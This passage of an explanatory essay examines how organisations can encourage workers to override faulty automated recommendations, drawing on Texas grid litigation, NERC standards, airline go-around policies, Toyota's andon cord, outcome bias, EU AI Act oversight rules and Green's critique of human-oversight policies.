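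The court ruled in June 2025 that the claims were inadequate as written. Bloomberg Law's *Uri Storm Required Deadly Power Load Shed, Texas Justices Say* (2025) reports that customers could try again only if they argued that the utilities could have saved lives while still obeying the order. KERA News (2025) called this a relatively narrow pathway. So the utilities were fairly well protected for cutting supply, but not for cutting it with gross negligence. Establishing this took more than four years, and a worried operator may care about the length of the litigation as much as its result.

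A company could make the same distinction for planners by promising not to penalise them for an override if they cite a specific fact and stay within agreed limits, while still holding them responsible for carelessness, such as typing 2,100 fans instead of 210. Evidence from the electricity industry doesn't show how much such a promise would speed planners up, because the Task Force's follow-up gave no figures on whether operators had become quicker to shed load.

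NERC's 2014 proposal also addresses disagreement among reliability coordinators, who each oversee a large part of the grid. If they disagreed about whether there was an emergency, every affected coordinator would have to operate as though there was one. The coordinator who identified it would draw up a plan, and the others would carry it out unless it broke safety, equipment or legal rules. The person who raises the alarm therefore doesn't have to convince the others before they act. Similarly, if a planner reported that a port had closed and her manager doubted it, the company could treat the port as closed until one of them had checked. This makes sense only where a false alarm does less harm than a missed one, which may not be the case for goods such as fresh fish.

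### Abandoning a landing

Airlines set conditions that an aircraft must meet as it comes in to land, including limits on its speed and rate of descent. If an approach doesn't meet these conditions, it is unstable, and the pilots are supposed to *go around* by climbing away and either trying again or landing elsewhere. Going around burns fuel and delays passengers, and pilots may worry about having to explain it. Under a no-fault policy, the airline promises not to punish them for it.

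Pilots seldom abandon an unstable approach. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reported that about 4% of approaches were unstable, and that only about 3% of those ended in a go-around. Out of 10,000 approaches, 400 would be unstable and pilots would abandon 12 of them.

There is no good evidence that no-fault policies have changed this. The 3% figure covers the whole industry, so it can't be used to compare airlines with and without such a policy. The low rate does suggest that a written rule is not enough, because the airlines' own rules already required pilots to go around. The Flight Safety Foundation began its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* in 2011 to learn why pilots complied so poorly.

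Fear of punishment may not be the main reason pilots avoid going around. A pilot who is slightly too fast may expect to land safely, and will usually be right. Going around also has risks, which the Foundation says the industry must understand before it encourages more go-arounds.

A no-fault policy for going around can also fail if pilots expect no blame for landing either. If nobody asks about the 388 landings, a pilot has no personal reason to prefer going around, even if the airline would never punish her for it. Similarly, in the earlier model, even a short form can deter a planner from overriding the software if he expects almost no blame for following it. An airline could correct the imbalance by using recorded flight data to ask pilots about unstable approaches that ended in a landing.

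### Toyota's cord

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord above the workstations. It is called the *andon* cord, after the board that lights up to show where the problem is. Some plants now use buttons instead.

Pulling the cord calls the team leader, who must come to the workstation and help. The line keeps moving at first, and they have until the car reaches the end of that workstation, often about a minute, to deal with the problem. If they succeed, the leader cancels the call and the line never stops. Otherwise, that section of the line stops until they have fixed it. The leader is then supposed to find out what caused the problem so that it doesn't happen again.

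This removes much of the social risk for the worker. She has to report a problem, but she doesn't have to prove that it justifies stopping the line. Once she pulls the cord, the line stops unless the leader comes to her and decides to keep it moving, and he shares responsibility for what happens next. Under an approval rule for overrides, by contrast, the planner has to find her manager and persuade him, or the original order goes out.

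The evidence that the cord itself works is weak. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a closed GM plant in Fremont, California, with Toyota's methods and many of the former workers, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. But Toyota also changed the training, the teamwork and how managers treated staff, so we can't credit the improvement to the cord. A company that installed a cord but let supervisors scold people for pulling it would probably get little benefit.

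A planning department could copy the cord with a "help" button that requires a supervisor to respond before the order goes out. Deciding what should happen if nobody responds would be harder. A worker can finish a stopped car later, but pausing is not always safe for a planner. If the fan order stops, the warehouse gets no fans, and if it goes ahead, it goes to a supplier whose workers are on strike. The company would therefore need a deputy who can make the decision when the supervisor is away.

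### Judging an override by what the planner knew

Managers usually review an override after they know how it turned out, so a reasonable decision that ended badly looks foolish. Psychologists call this mistake *outcome bias*.

In the earlier strike example, the company wants the planner to act so early that about seven in ten of her overrides will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who judges each override by its result will criticise her for most of them, even though they were good decisions.

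The manager should instead ask what the planner knew when she acted and what harm waiting would have caused. The Texas court took a similar approach. According to Bloomberg Law, it found nothing in the customers' claims to suggest that the companies had done less than their best under time pressure. To allow this kind of review, the software could save the stock figures, alerts and messages available at the time, and the planner could record how likely she thought an error was. Someone who doesn't know the result could then judge the decision.

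Under this rule, a planner can defend any single override by saying that the risk looked real, but the organisation can still check her judgement against the results of many overrides. If she made 50 overrides and gave each a 30% chance of being needed, about 15 should turn out to have been needed. If only three were, she is overestimating the risk. The overrides must concern separate events, because 50 overrides for a single port closure may all prove right or wrong together, and so reveal little more about her judgement than one would.

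No trial appears to have tested whether reviewing overrides this way makes planners act sooner. It would probably work only if planners saw managers keep to it after an expensive mistake.

### Asking about recommendations that planners follow

A company could also ask a planner for a reason when she follows a recommendation despite a warning, such as a late shipment or a supplier's message. If 6 of her 300 daily orders carry a warning and each explanation takes a minute, this adds six minutes to her day. Explaining all 300 would take five hours, and her answers would soon become meaningless.

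In the model, suppose that following a doubtful order requires the same paperwork as overriding it. The procedural costs then cancel out, and the threshold becomes

*b* / (*b* + *f*)

where *b* is the blame for a needless override and *f* is the blame for following a wrong recommendation. With the earlier figures (*b* = 3 and *f* = 1), this is 75%, so the planner acts on day 6 instead of day 7. If managers also blame both mistakes equally, the threshold falls to 50% and she acts on day 5. That is still two days later than the company wants. Since a missed override costs it four times as much as a needless one, it would have to blame the planner four times as heavily for a missed one to bring her threshold down to 20%. Equal treatment is fair to the planner, but it doesn't reflect what the mistakes cost.

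Laboratory research on accountability supports asking about both choices, but nobody seems to have tested this with planners. Grid companies do something similar. Under TOP-001-6, a transmission operator must ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and must keep evidence of this even when nothing needed correcting. The standard does not show whether this record-keeping improves decisions.

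Reviewing a random sample of both kinds of decision would reveal errors that a review of overrides alone would miss. Suppose planners make 1,000 decisions in a month, and a reviewer checks 20 of each kind against what the planners knew:

| | Decisions | Reviewed | Poor decisions in sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 950 | 20 | 4 | 190 |
| Overrode it | 50 | 20 | 8 | 20 |

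Most of the poor decisions came from following recommendations, because planners followed them much more often than they overrode them. A manager who read only the override reports would never see these decisions, even though 20% of the followed recommendations were poor decisions, compared with 40% of overrides.

At ten minutes each, the 40 reviews would take less than seven hours. With such a small sample, the true number of recommendations that planners should not have followed could be anywhere from about 50 to 400. The company would need several months of reviews to judge the department, and much longer to judge one planner. The sample should also be random. If managers choose which decisions to review, they will tend to pick the ones that went wrong, and planners will learn to fear the review.

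### Treating an override as a report of a fault

An override feels less like disobedience if the company uses it to find out what is wrong with the software. An older grid standard described in NERC's 2014 document took this approach to disagreements between people. When reliability coordinators could not agree on whether there was a problem, they had to look for the cause of the disagreement, such as bad data or faulty tools. If there was no time to do that first, they had to act as though the problem existed.

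In the fan example, the planner's override would go to whoever maintains the shipping data. That person would correct the record of the 120 missing fans and check whether the software was counting other shipments from the same supplier. The planner should then hear what happened, because people who get no answer may stop reporting problems.

Amazon's misspelled colours and doctors' comments on a faulty blood pressure alert suggest that complaints can lead to useful repairs, but not that planners become less afraid to override. A company shouldn't automatically train its software to imitate overrides, since planners often raise forecasts out of optimism. It should correct factual errors once someone has confirmed them, and test any broader change on past orders.

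### What the EU's AI Act requires

The law can also give people formal authority to override. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decline to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

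These rules would not cover the fan order. The main list of high-risk uses, in Annex III of the Act, includes some systems that plan work or allocate help:

- software that assigns tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits;
- software that public authorities use to decide who may receive essential benefits and services;
- software that dispatches emergency services or sorts emergency patients by urgency;
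- safety components in the management of road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and critical digital infrastructure.

A successor to Poland's profiling system might therefore count as high-risk. Amazon's staffing software might also count if Amazon used it in Europe and it assigned people by build or age, as one warehouse manager wanted. Ordinary software for ordering, stock and delivery is not on the high-risk list.

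The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the last category in July 2026. A safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient doesn't qualify. An electricity company's tool for cutting fuel costs would probably fall outside the rules, even if a bad recommendation could contribute to a shortage. The provider determines a product's intended purpose, so whether the rules apply may depend largely on how the provider describes it.

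The same regulation postponed the start date for the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 14 will give people the ability to override but little protection from the consequences. It does not forbid an employer to demand a written reason for every override, or to hold a bad override against an employee at her next appraisal. An employee could argue that someone who is punished for overriding lacks the authority that Article 26 requires, but courts have not yet had the chance to decide this.

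### Can a right to override make things worse?

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 documents on how governments should use algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require human review to be meaningful.

He says most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that a policy that relies on them anyway makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use, because the agency can point to the person who approves each decision. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of those who built or bought the software.

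Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before it does so, rather than simply remove the person or ban all algorithms. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after it had democratic approval.

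One reply to Green is that people sometimes catch errors. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County often resisted wrong risk scores, and the spare parts buyers who adjusted forecasts increased profits. These cases are consistent with Green's argument, because he asks for evidence that oversight works in a particular setting, and an agency could offer studies like these. They suggest that oversight does not always fail, but the judges who did worse than the algorithm are a reason not to assume that it will work.

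Another reply is that a review before adoption can't anticipate every disruption. An agency might properly approve software in March and find it badly wrong in October, when a port closes. Somebody would still have to notice the problem and act quickly. Green's proposal lets an agency keep human oversight that it has shown to work, but evidence from ordinary months may not hold in a crisis.

Green proposes public approval for governments' high-stakes decisions, and it would also be excessive for a retailer's fan orders. A company could still require those who choose the software to justify it before planners have to justify departing from it. Before relying on planners to catch the software's errors, the company could give them a test set of orders containing known errors, such as an expected shipment that will never arrive, and count how many they notice and how many they correct. Some planners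 could work under the company's usual override rules and others under none. If both groups noticed the errors but planners under the usual rules corrected fewer, the company would have evidence that its rules were discouraging necessary overrides.
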